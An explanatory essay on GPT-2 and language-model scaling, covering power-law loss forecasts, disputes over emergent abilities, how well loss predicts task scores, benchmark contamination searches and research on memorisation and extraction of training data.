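The main part of a transformer of this design has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is the length of the vector for each token. For the largest GPT-2 that is 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1,475 million. Dividing N_c by this number gives about 59,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives 2.31. The same calculation for all four models gives these predictions, which are not measured results:

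| Corrected total parameters | Parameters without embeddings | Predicted loss | Predicted perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 85 million | 2.87 | 17.6 |
| 355 million | 302 million | 2.60 | 13.5 |
| 774 million | 708 million | 2.44 | 11.5 |
| 1,558 million | 1,475 million | 2.31 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage, whereas in a log-linear trend it would cut the loss by the same amount. The two are hard to tell apart over a range as short as GPT-2's. At the power law's rate, a tenfold increase would cut the loss by 0.46 starting from the smallest model and by 0.37 starting from the largest. Some slowing is therefore expected under the power law, but much less than in LAMBADA accuracy, where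 the gains halved.

Returns to model size diminish severely. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large, or more than 13 trillion parameters in GPT-2's case. But the law held over six orders of magnitude in size, with no sign of deviation for the largest models. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, also fell, staying a nearly constant amount above the loss on WebText2. The improvement is therefore less likely to have come from quirks of one collection of web pages.

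Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero however large the model becomes. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten or so, and a loss of 1.7 per token. Later versions of the law add a floor to the formula and apply the power law only to the excess above it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the law in this form and treats it as a local empirical model, because different ranges of size and data can have different slopes.

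The trend with model size also depends on how much text each model is trained on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Many large models built in the intervening years were therefore too big for the amount of text used to train them. If a laboratory enlarges its models without adding enough text, returns will diminish sooner than they need to.

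The floor also affects how impressive a given improvement looks. In the table above, the loss falls by a fifth, from 2.87 to 2.31. If the floor is 1.7, the excess over it falls by nearly half, from 1.17 to 0.61. Kaplan and colleagues similarly noted that a small reduction in this excess might correspond to a large change in quality. They compared the loss to overall economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies people invent along the way. Their paper contains the best evidence that GPT-2 was one step on a regular curve, but it also gives a reason not to conclude that nothing qualitative had changed.

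### Forecasts from GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. It is therefore the natural test of whether GPT-2's trend continues in larger models.

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, one forecaster made predictions about a future GPT-3, then scored them when the model appeared. The predictions about its release date, size and training data were good. The forecaster expected it in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters and about 400 GB of training text; OpenAI used 570 GB. The predictions about its abilities were much worse. The forecaster expected the model to turn text into pictures and pictures into text as well, and GPT-3 did neither. The prediction that it would reach "70 per cent of human performance" on language, translation and text was too vague to score.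 This is one person's list, but it shows that extrapolating the trend in model size was easier than predicting what a larger model could do.

Even people who expected scaling to work doubted how far it would go. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern admitted to being surprised by GPT-3. The results of several models released after GPT-2 had suggested to Gwern that the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Instead, GPT-3's loss continued along the power law well beyond the model sizes from which Kaplan and colleagues had derived it. They had published the law four months before GPT-3, so this counts as a successful forecast.

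Gwern's essay says that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss. The 2020 formula predicts a loss of about 1.60 for a model of GPT-3's size, which is 30% below GPT-2's 2.31. The predicted perplexity does halve, from 10 to 5, and Gwern may have meant perplexity.

The scaling hypothesis is a much bolder claim than the power law. It holds that intelligence comes from simple units and learning algorithms applied at a large enough scale to varied enough experience, so new abilities will appear without anyone designing them. Gwern suggested how a smooth fall in loss could produce such abilities. A network can reduce its loss on sums by memorising examples, and tens of thousands of memorised sums may take up no more space than a general procedure for addition. But web text contains far more sums than that. As training continues, the list of examples becomes too long to store, and a network that has the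 general procedure predicts better. At some point the network comes to rely on the procedure and can suddenly add numbers it has never seen. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-3's arithmetic, but in 2020 it was still a conjecture, as nobody had examined the inside of the network to test it.

Task scores were harder to forecast than loss. On Natural Questions, the smallest WebText model scored about 0.8% and the largest, GPT-2, scored 4.1%. If the trend is log-linear, so that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, a model the size of GPT-3 should score about 10%. If each tenfold increase instead multiplies the score by the same factor, it should score 87%. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with worked examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 also had. A log-linear forecast made in 2019 would therefore have been far too low, at least on this test. Size was not the only cause of the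 improvement, because GPT-3 was also trained on more text from more sources.

Brown and colleagues had a better basis for such forecasts because they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose steadily when the prompt contained no examples and faster when it contained some, so the measured effect of size depends on how the model is prompted.

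### Whether larger models were more able or easier to prompt

That observation is central to nostalgebraist's unfinished 2021 essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect language model would need most human abilities, but he doubted that each affordable increase in size made models noticeably more intelligent. He thought most of the advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and that further scaling mainly removed noise, making abilities more reliable and easier to elicit.

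His main argument is that a score from a prompt depends on both whether the model works out which task the person wants and whether it can do that task. Larger models get better at both. Suppose a small model identifies the task 40% of the time and then succeeds in half of those cases, for a score of 20%. A larger one identifies it 80% of the time and then succeeds in 60%, for a score of 48%. The score more than doubles, though the ability to do the task grows by only a fifth.

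He pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT, which was 500 times smaller. Fine-tuning gives a model a direct signal of what people want from it, and he thought that results from prompting badly understated what a model could do. The comparison is not entirely fair, because fine-tuning also teaches the model how to do the task, and BERT usually saw many more examples than GPT-3. But nostalgebraist later noted that training only the prompt, while leaving the model's weights unchanged, had made GPT models competitive with BERTs of similar size on a standard set of language tests. That supports his view that ordinary prompts had failed to show some of the smaller models' ability.

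His forecast held up much less well than his criticism of the tests. He expected future language models to automate routine work with text but to remain weak at abstract reasoning, and to be no smarter in any respect than GPT-3 or even GPT-2. When he published the draft, he said he no longer fully endorsed all of it. By 2026 language models were producing major new results in mathematics, which shows that the limits he saw in 2021 were not limits of the approach. Those models had a great deal of further training after next-token prediction, so the results don't show whether size alone would have been enough.

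### Emergent abilities

If smooth loss can hide changes in ability, some abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this idea its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a chart, performance stays near the level of guessing up to a certain size and then climbs quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among Wei and colleagues' examples.

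GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest case of abrupt improvement with size in the GPT series. Brown and colleagues trained eight models and tested them on two-digit addition with worked examples in the prompt. The six smallest (up to 6.7 billion parameters) got fewer than 20% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got more than half, and the largest got all of them. The rise starts well above GPT-2's size, so the same test on the four WebText models would probably have shown only poor scores, with no sign of the later improvement.

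Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) says that GPT-2 had qualitatively new capabilities compared with the first GPT, and its main example is writing long, coherent texts. That may be right, but we would need coherence scores for both models to check it.

### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

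| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 is the largest improvement in accuracy per token, yet it raises the exact-match score only from near zero to 11%. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as large an improvement, but it raises the score from 11% to 60%. Someone who looks only at complete answers sees a model that can't do the task and then one that mostly can, even though accuracy per token improved gradually.

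Gaps between the tested sizes make this worse. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the effect as sampling a steep curve at only a few points. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise in that range would look like a single leap. Small tests also distort the results. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a test of 100 problems nine times out of ten, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

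Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, and the sharp rise became gradual. They also found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, showed no emergence. When they changed the metric for several tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly, the emergence disappeared.

This helps explain why GPT-2's own results looked so smooth. LAMBADA requires only one word, the Children's Book Test offers ten choices, and CoQA gives partial credit for overlapping words. Hardly any test in OpenAI's paper requires a long answer to be exactly right. The same four models might have improved less regularly on different tests.

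### Objections to this explanation

For a person who asks for a sum, an answer with nine correct digits out of ten may be useless. Exact match is therefore the right measure for that person, even though it makes steady improvement look sudden, and the change from 11% to 60% can still matter a great deal. But the arithmetic above shows that a sudden rise in the score doesn't imply a sudden change inside the model.

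Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to score arithmetic. If the right answer is 4,237, then 4,238 and 9,237 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A model could improve on such a measure by learning what answers usually look like, without learning to add. Wei and colleagues had already tried several partial-credit metrics on three tasks where models had to write an answer, and the sudden rise remained under every metric.

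Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. If questions have four options that are right equally often, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75, half as much, but both models are right a quarter of the time and neither has learned anything about the questions. A continuous metric can therefore improve smoothly when a model is only learning to spread its probabilities more evenly.

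Du and colleagues proposed plotting ability against loss instead of model size. They compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, as well as smaller ones, and found that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, then rose, even on continuous metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

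This definition helps when comparing GPT-2 with later models, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. An earlier comparison on 74 multiple-choice tasks also found that perplexity predicted performance well regardless of model size. If the thresholds are real, an ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. But researchers have to find the threshold by observation, and they could not have calculated it from the four WebText models.

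The two camps partly mean different things by emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the metric argument is mainly about predictability. If an ability counts as emergent because nobody could have predicted it, a metric that reveals steady progress beforehand makes it less emergent. Du and colleagues ask whether there is a turning point at all, and there can be one even if it is predictable.

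There is evidence that the model size at which an ability appears depends partly on how the model is tested, as nostalgebraist's argument about prompts would suggest. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can bring out abilities in smaller models that had seemed to lack them.

### Differences between training runs

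Nearly all the charts in this dispute show one training run per model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random starting values. The models were from Pythia, a family of openly available language models with copies saved throughout training.

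In one test the model had to continue a sequence that repeated an earlier one. At the smaller sizes some runs learned this and others never did. With 160 or 410 million parameters all ten runs learned it, though at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps later in a run of 143,000 steps.

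The metric is unlikely to explain this abruptness, because the probability of a single token is a continuous measure. The researchers traced the change to certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier positions it draws on. These heads began attending to the right places in the sequence just when the ability appeared. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change on the copy of the model from just before it, the earlier copy did the task nearly as well as the later one.

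A simpler experiment shows how a gradual change can be the sum of many sudden ones. The team trained a small transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in a series of steps, each of which came from learning the rule for one output. A web-scale language model learns an enormous number of such patterns at different times. If each contributes a tiny part of the loss, the sum will look smooth. Wei (2024) notes in *Intuitions on Language Models* that overall accuracy can likewise rise smoothly while individual tasks improve suddenly.

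The results also cast doubt on charts that show only one run at each model size. Baherwani and colleagues build on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that runs of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, and that the share of successful runs grows with size. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The average success rate doubles without any threshold. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence, and a 12% chance of seeing the reverse.

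This applies to the WebText models, since OpenAI reported one run of each. It probably had little effect on an average over thousands of LAMBADA passages, but it could affect an ability that depends on one learned pattern. The largest model in the experiments had only about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-2, the tasks were simple, and most of the abrupt changes occurred over the course of training. The experiments show that sudden learning happens, but they don't show that GPT-2 had learned anything the smaller WebText models had missed.

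### Loss as a guide to ability

Even without sudden changes, loss doesn't reliably predict task scores. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. If it gives the correct option 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it gets the question right. If the others have 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, it gets the question wrong, even though the correct option still has 0.30. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which the overall loss hardly reflects.

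One attempt to predict eight benchmark scores for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from much smaller models was within 2 points on four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Lourie and colleagues reviewed many such trends in 2025 and found that only 39% were predictable, meaning that they followed a simple line. The regular trend that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss does not necessarily hold for the kind of task scores that GPT-2's reputation is based on.

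The question came up again in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its recent models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress that developers could use to set safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unpublished text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

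That is a break in progress over time, and it doesn't contradict the power law, because the models differ in design and training data as well as size. The flat part of the chart is more relevant to GPT-2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. It attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to training after next-token prediction. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its first stage of training, but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

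Loss is a better guide to ability for GPT-2, which had no second stage of training, than for these later models, but you still can't tell from it which abilities to expect. In a discussion of the Schaeffer paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, one commenter complained of not knowing what perplexity a model would need to reach to reorganise a codebase by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the same complaint about OpenAI's new chart, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

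OpenAI has now attempted something close to such a prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the company puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says its first groundbreaking results in mathematics came with a model at about 0.76. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not name any.

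## Whether GPT-2 had memorised the answers

A larger model can lower its loss by learning better general rules or by storing more of its training text, and GPT-2's scores at different sizes don't show which it did. To check, Radford and colleagues searched WebText for pieces of the test sets and compared GPT-2's predictions on its training text with its predictions on text it hadn't seen.

### Kinds of memorisation

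A model can arrive at a right answer in several ways, some of which count against a claim of general ability more than others.

| Source of the answer | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | GPT-2 continues the Gettysburg Address from its first sentence and a half | Works only for text that occurred in that wording |
| Near-duplicate of a test item | The test asks who was heavy when a man couldn't lift his son, and a web page has "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" | Fails on questions with no close relative in the training text |
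| Recall of a fact | Asked which river is associated with Rome, GPT-2 names the Tiber | Fails on facts the training text does not state |
| Exposure to the format | Web pages showed GPT-2 that a summary follows "TL;DR:" | Supplies the form of an answer but not its content |
| Generalisation | A model adds two numbers whose sum appears on no page | Fails on problems outside the rule it has learned |

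*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, points out that a model that has stored a passage word for word has also stored any fact in it, though only in a low-level form. A model that has stored only the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" may complete it correctly but fail when asked which country has Canberra as its capital.

For some questions, recall is the right behaviour. Nobody can work out the capital of Australia from general principles, and a model that relied on capitals usually being the largest cities would answer Sydney. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. When they prompted GPT-2 with "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it added 94107, a correct zip code for the city. They accepted that this was memorisation in some abstract sense, but they wanted a definition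 that covered only the unintended kind. They treated a zip code as ordinary knowledge if it appears on thousands of pages and as a possible leak if it appears on only two or three.

Whether memorisation undermines a score depends on what the test is for. OpenAI used Natural Questions to find out what information GPT-2 contained, so the test ought to reward remembered facts. Remembered answers to Winograd schemas do undermine the score, because the schemas are meant to test common-sense reasoning.

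### Searching WebText for the test sets

Radford and colleagues knew that 3.3% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, overlapped between the training and test sets. To look for the same problem in WebText, they searched for eight-word sequences that it shared with the test sets.

They first reduced the text to lower-case letters and digits with single spaces between words, so that differences in capitals or punctuation could not hide a match. They then entered WebText's eight-word sequences into Bloom filters, which are compact records of which items belong to a very large set. A Bloom filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each item, several fixed formulas compute positions in the row, and the software writes a 1 at each. To look an item up, the software computes its positions again and checks that they all contain a 1. This never misses an item in the set, but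 it occasionally gives a false match because other items happen to have filled all the positions.

The researchers built their filters to keep such false matches below one in 100 million. As a check, they looked up a million generated strings and found none of them. They then looked up the eight-word sequences of each test set and calculated what percentage also occurred in WebText.

To see what this method can and cannot find, suppose a test contains the sentence "The nurse thanked the driver because he had waited outside the clinic" and asks who had waited. The sentence has 12 words, so it contains five sequences of eight consecutive words.

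| Sentence in the training text | Matching sequences | Gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "THE NURSE thanked the driver, because he had waited!" | 2 of 5 | No |
| "The nurse thanked the cyclist because he had waited outside the clinic." | 0 of 5 | No |
| "The driver had waited outside the clinic, so the nurse thanked him." | 0 of 5 | Yes |

The search finds the partial copy despite the capitals and added punctuation. It misses the second sentence because changing one word near the middle leaves no unbroken run of eight matching words. It also misses the paraphrase, which is the only one of the three that says who waited. The search can also falsely flag unrelated texts that share a common eight-word phrase.

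### What the search found

The percentages below show how much of each test set also appears in WebText and how much appears in the same dataset's training set.

| Test set | Overlap with its own training set | Overlap with WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
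| Average | 5.9% | 3.2% |

The earlier record holders had trained on these collections' own training sets, so they too could benefit from duplicates. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-2 beat them. This argument is weaker for WikiText-2 and text8, whose test sets overlap more with WebText than with their official training sets. The highest figure in the table is for One Billion Word, the one collection on which GPT-2 fell short of the record.

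Some of the duplication within collections is due to carelessness. One of WikiText-103's 60 test articles is also in its training set. Wikipedia editors also reuse paragraphs, for instance in articles about different battles of the Korean War.

Radford and colleagues estimated how much overlap raised GPT-2's scores on several tests. When they removed every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, still well above the earlier record, and perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7. GPT-2 did better on passages with more than 15% overlap, by about 2 points of perplexity, but only one passage in 200 had significant overlap.

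About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on these. Across all the kinds of text in the test, this overlap accounted for an estimated 0.5 to 1.0 points of GPT-2's score of 55. GPT-2 could not have seen the questions, because CoQA came out after WebText's cutoff date for links.

Ten Winograd schemas shared an eight-word sequence with WebText. Two of these matches were spurious, and only one of the other eight schemas appeared in a context that gave away the answer. With 273 questions in the test, that one could change the score by less than 0.4 percentage points. WebText also contained a whole book from the Children's Book Test, *The Jungle Book*, so the researchers reported results on a different part of that dataset.

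*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* also reports that none of the 30 Natural Questions that GPT-2 answered most confidently appear in WebText, so GPT-2 did not copy these answers from a quiz page with the same wording. It must still have learned from its training text that, for example, Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*.

This is good evidence that copied test text contributed little to the scores. It is much weaker evidence about paraphrases, and Radford and colleagues suggested that fuzzier matching could help.

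Developers have been slow to take up that suggestion. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveys model releases from seven developers and reports that the methods they named for removing test questions from training data compare wording. The one exception is Google, which mentioned comparing meaning for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details. In November 2026 the developers of a family of open models were still searching for matching eight-token sequences, and they concede in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that a paraphrased or translated test item "will not be found".

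### A closer look at the Winograd schemas

People like to quote Winograd schemas, so they are an obvious place to look for hidden overlap. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020), Emami, Trischler and colleagues used a looser search than OpenAI's. For the schema about the man and his son, they looked for any sentence with "couldn't lift" followed within ten words by "was so heavy", and ranked the matches by how many other words they shared with the question.

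They searched the training text of BERT and of its successor RoBERTa, whose training data included a public imitation of WebText. They found at least one match in RoBERTa's text for 252 of the 273 schemas. BERT's smaller collection had matches for 53, and BERT answered 79.2% of these correctly, compared with 69.5% of the rest. The researchers warned that the matched schemas might simply be easier.

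Exact copies of a schema seemed to give no advantage. RoBERTa's lead on matched questions disappeared when only the closest matches, many of them exact copies, were counted. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" leaves "he" as ambiguous as before. The sentence about Tom and Melissa is more useful, because "she" can only be Melissa. OpenAI's search was therefore best at finding the kind of overlap that helps least on this test. The figures for RoBERTa do not apply to GPT-2, whose training text was much smaller, but the count of ten overlapping schemas probably underestimates how many had a similar, helpful sentence in WebText.

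Some schemas are also easy for a model that has seen nothing like them. In "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", a model can choose the building because writers call buildings famous more often than they call maps famous. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, classed 37 of the 273 schemas as solvable by such associations. In a later version of the study, they tested the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, then the largest available. With the better of two scoring methods, it got 91.9% of the 37 schemas right but only 65.7% of the others.

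They also swapped the two candidates in 131 schemas where this reverses the right answer, for example by exchanging Emma and Janie in a sentence about passing a ball. GPT-2 should have changed its answer every time, but did so in only 63% of cases. Its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, which is still nearly three standard errors above guessing. Word associations and biases toward particular names explain part of GPT-2's score, but it still did better than guessing when either was removed.

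*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter way of scoring. Almost every schema has a twin that differs in a word or phrase and has the opposite answer. For example, the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small. A model that ignores this difference gets one of the two right and scores 50%. The stricter method gives a point only when a model gets both right, which happens 25% of the time with random guessing.

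They did not test GPT-2, but its published score implies that it got both sentences right in between 41% and 71% of pairs. It made 80 errors on a set of 136 pairs and one extra sentence. The share is 41%, or 56 pairs, if every error fell in a different pair, and 71% if the errors came two to a pair.

Even the lower figure is well above 25%, but the schemas contain other clues. Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could solve by reasoning about trophies and suitcases. A version of RoBERTa trained on similar questions still got both twins right 40% of the time. GPT-2 had no such training, so it may not have learned the same clues, but its overall score doesn't rule out that it used them. Elazar and colleagues also found the trophy sentence on several websites, two of them in a web archive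 of the kind RoBERTa had trained on, and suspected that the model had memorised it.

### Similar loss on familiar and unfamiliar text

OpenAI's other check, which did not depend on matching words, compared how well GPT-2 predicted its training pages with how well it predicted WebText pages held back from training. If it had mostly memorised the training pages, it should have predicted them far better. It predicted both about equally well, and results on both improved together as the models grew. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that even the largest model was underfitting, meaning that it had not yet learned everything it could from the training text.

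The improvement on unseen pages is strong evidence of generalisation, because memorising training text lowers a model's loss on new text only if the new text repeats it. This evidence concerns next-word prediction in general and does not show how GPT-2 answered any particular test question.

GPT-2 did slightly better at predicting pages it had seen in training than new ones. According to Carlini and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI, GPT-2 went through WebText about 12 times, and its training loss was roughly 10% below its loss on held-out text. Under the power law for loss, a model would have to be about four times as large to cut its loss by 10%.

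The average gap can also be small even when a model has memorised many individual passages. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 per token on ordinary text, but has memorised one document in every thousand, or 8,000 in a collection of 8 million, so well that its loss on those is only 0.1. This lowers its average training loss by 0.0024, or about a tenth of one per cent, which is too small to notice on a chart.

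A model can underfit its training data on average and still memorise passages that are repeated often. A passage that occurs 40 times contributes 40 times as much to the total loss as one that occurs once, so training pushes the model harder to fit it exactly, even while the model is still learning to predict ordinary prose. Comparing training and held-out loss can also miss memorisation when copies of the same text are in both sets, because memorising that text lowers both losses.

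### Passages recovered from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorised particular passages. They generated 600,000 samples and selected 1,800 that GPT-2 or a comparison method flagged as possibly memorised. They then searched for these on the web and had OpenAI check them against WebText. Of the 1,800, 604 contained memorised training text.

News was the largest group, with 109 samples. Other groups included error logs, software licences, lists of names and religious texts. Thirty-two samples contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. When the researchers extended one sample of computer code, they recovered 1,450 lines of the original file.

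The clearest cases of memorisation are random strings. One sample contained a 36-character identifier that occurs in a single WebText document. GPT-2 could not have produced it by generalising, because the characters can't be predicted from the rest of the document. A news sentence is more ambiguous, since a good model might produce a common phrase without having memorised it.

A string found in only one document could still appear many times in GPT-2's training. The random strings that the researchers counted occurred between 10 and 311 times within their documents, and GPT-2 was trained on each document about 12 times. Repetition also mattered in a test on web addresses from one long page. The largest model could produce all those that occurred at least 33 times on the page, or about 400 times during training. The smallest model produced none of them without an extra hint.

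Larger models thus memorise more, so some scores could rise with model size partly because the models remember more text. This is most plausible for Natural Questions and least plausible for the loss on held-out pages.

Nobody knows how much GPT-2 memorised in total. The 604 memorised samples are 0.1% of those generated, but the researchers inspected only 1,800 samples and called the figure an extremely loose lower bound. What GPT-2 reproduces also depends on the prompt. Given "3.14159", it continued with the first 25 digits of pi, but given "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 digits right. A passage that one prompt fails to extract may therefore still be stored in the model.

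None of this shows that GPT-2 had memorised the answers to its tests. Carlini and colleagues were studying privacy, and the passages they describe are mostly news, logs and boilerplate rather than benchmark questions. Their results show that a small average gap does not rule out memorisation, but they do not change OpenAI's estimates for LAMBADA and CoQA.

Later researchers disagree about how much word-for-word extraction matters. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, calls the danger overstated because exact extraction usually requires text to be repeated many times in the training data, as the web addresses were. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which includes the largest GPT-2 among its models, counts a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly when always choosing the most probable token. This is the usual test, but it is imperfect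 because a model can fail it over one wrong comma or pass it by continuing a predictable list it has never seen. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses the same test with k set to 32, but questions whether such a strict definition is robust.

A model can even reproduce text whose exact wording was missing from its training data. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed a significant fraction of the sequences word for word. Many of the memorised texts were licences, which exist in numerous slightly different versions, so the new model had probably learned them from near copies.

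### How much GPT-2 copied in its own writing

Radford and colleagues also measured copying in GPT-2's ordinary output, which bears on whether its realistic prose was its own. They gave the model the openings of held-out web articles, had it write continuations, and used the eight-word search to check both these and the real continuations for sequences that also occurred in the training text. In the median real article, 2.6% of sequences matched. In most of GPT-2's continuations, less than 1% matched, and over 30% of the continuations had no matches.

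By this measure, GPT-2 copied less than people do. This is less surprising given that web articles quote speeches, reprint press releases and repeat standard notices. The result also depends on the sampling method. The researchers used top-k sampling with k = 40, which tends to lead the model away from a memorised passage. For example, GPT-2 recovered the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText, when it always took the most probable token. When it sampled freely, it typically drifted from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens and continued in a similar style.

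In 2021 McCoy and colleagues made the comparison at different scales for GPT-2 and three other language models. Small pieces of structure, such as which word depends on which, were less novel in the models' text than in human writing, but whole sentences were at least as novel. The models also occasionally copied long passages, some of them more than 1,000 words long.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that GPT-2 pieced its samples together from other people's paragraphs. It often reused phrases, but it usually combined them in new ways. The new combinations could still be nonsensical, as in its description of four-horned unicorns.

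### How much GPT-2 could have stored

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. To measure this limit, researchers need to separate what a model remembers about particular texts from what it knows about language in general. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did so by asking how many bits a model saves when it is used to compress a text. For a text x, a trained model with probabilities p and a reference model with probabilities r, their practical measure comes to

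unintended memorisation = log2( max(p(x), r(x)) / r(x) ).

The reference model stands for general knowledge. Suppose it assigns a passage a probability of 2^−100, so compressing the passage takes 100 bits. If the trained model assigns it 2^−30, compression takes only 30 bits, and the trained model has memorised the other 70. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the measure is zero. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training page that states the value of 2^100. A reference model that can do arithmetic already assigns the right answer a high probability, so the measure does not count a correct answer as memorised just because it was in the training text.

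To find the maximum a model can store, they trained small models of GPT-2's design on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount each model stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

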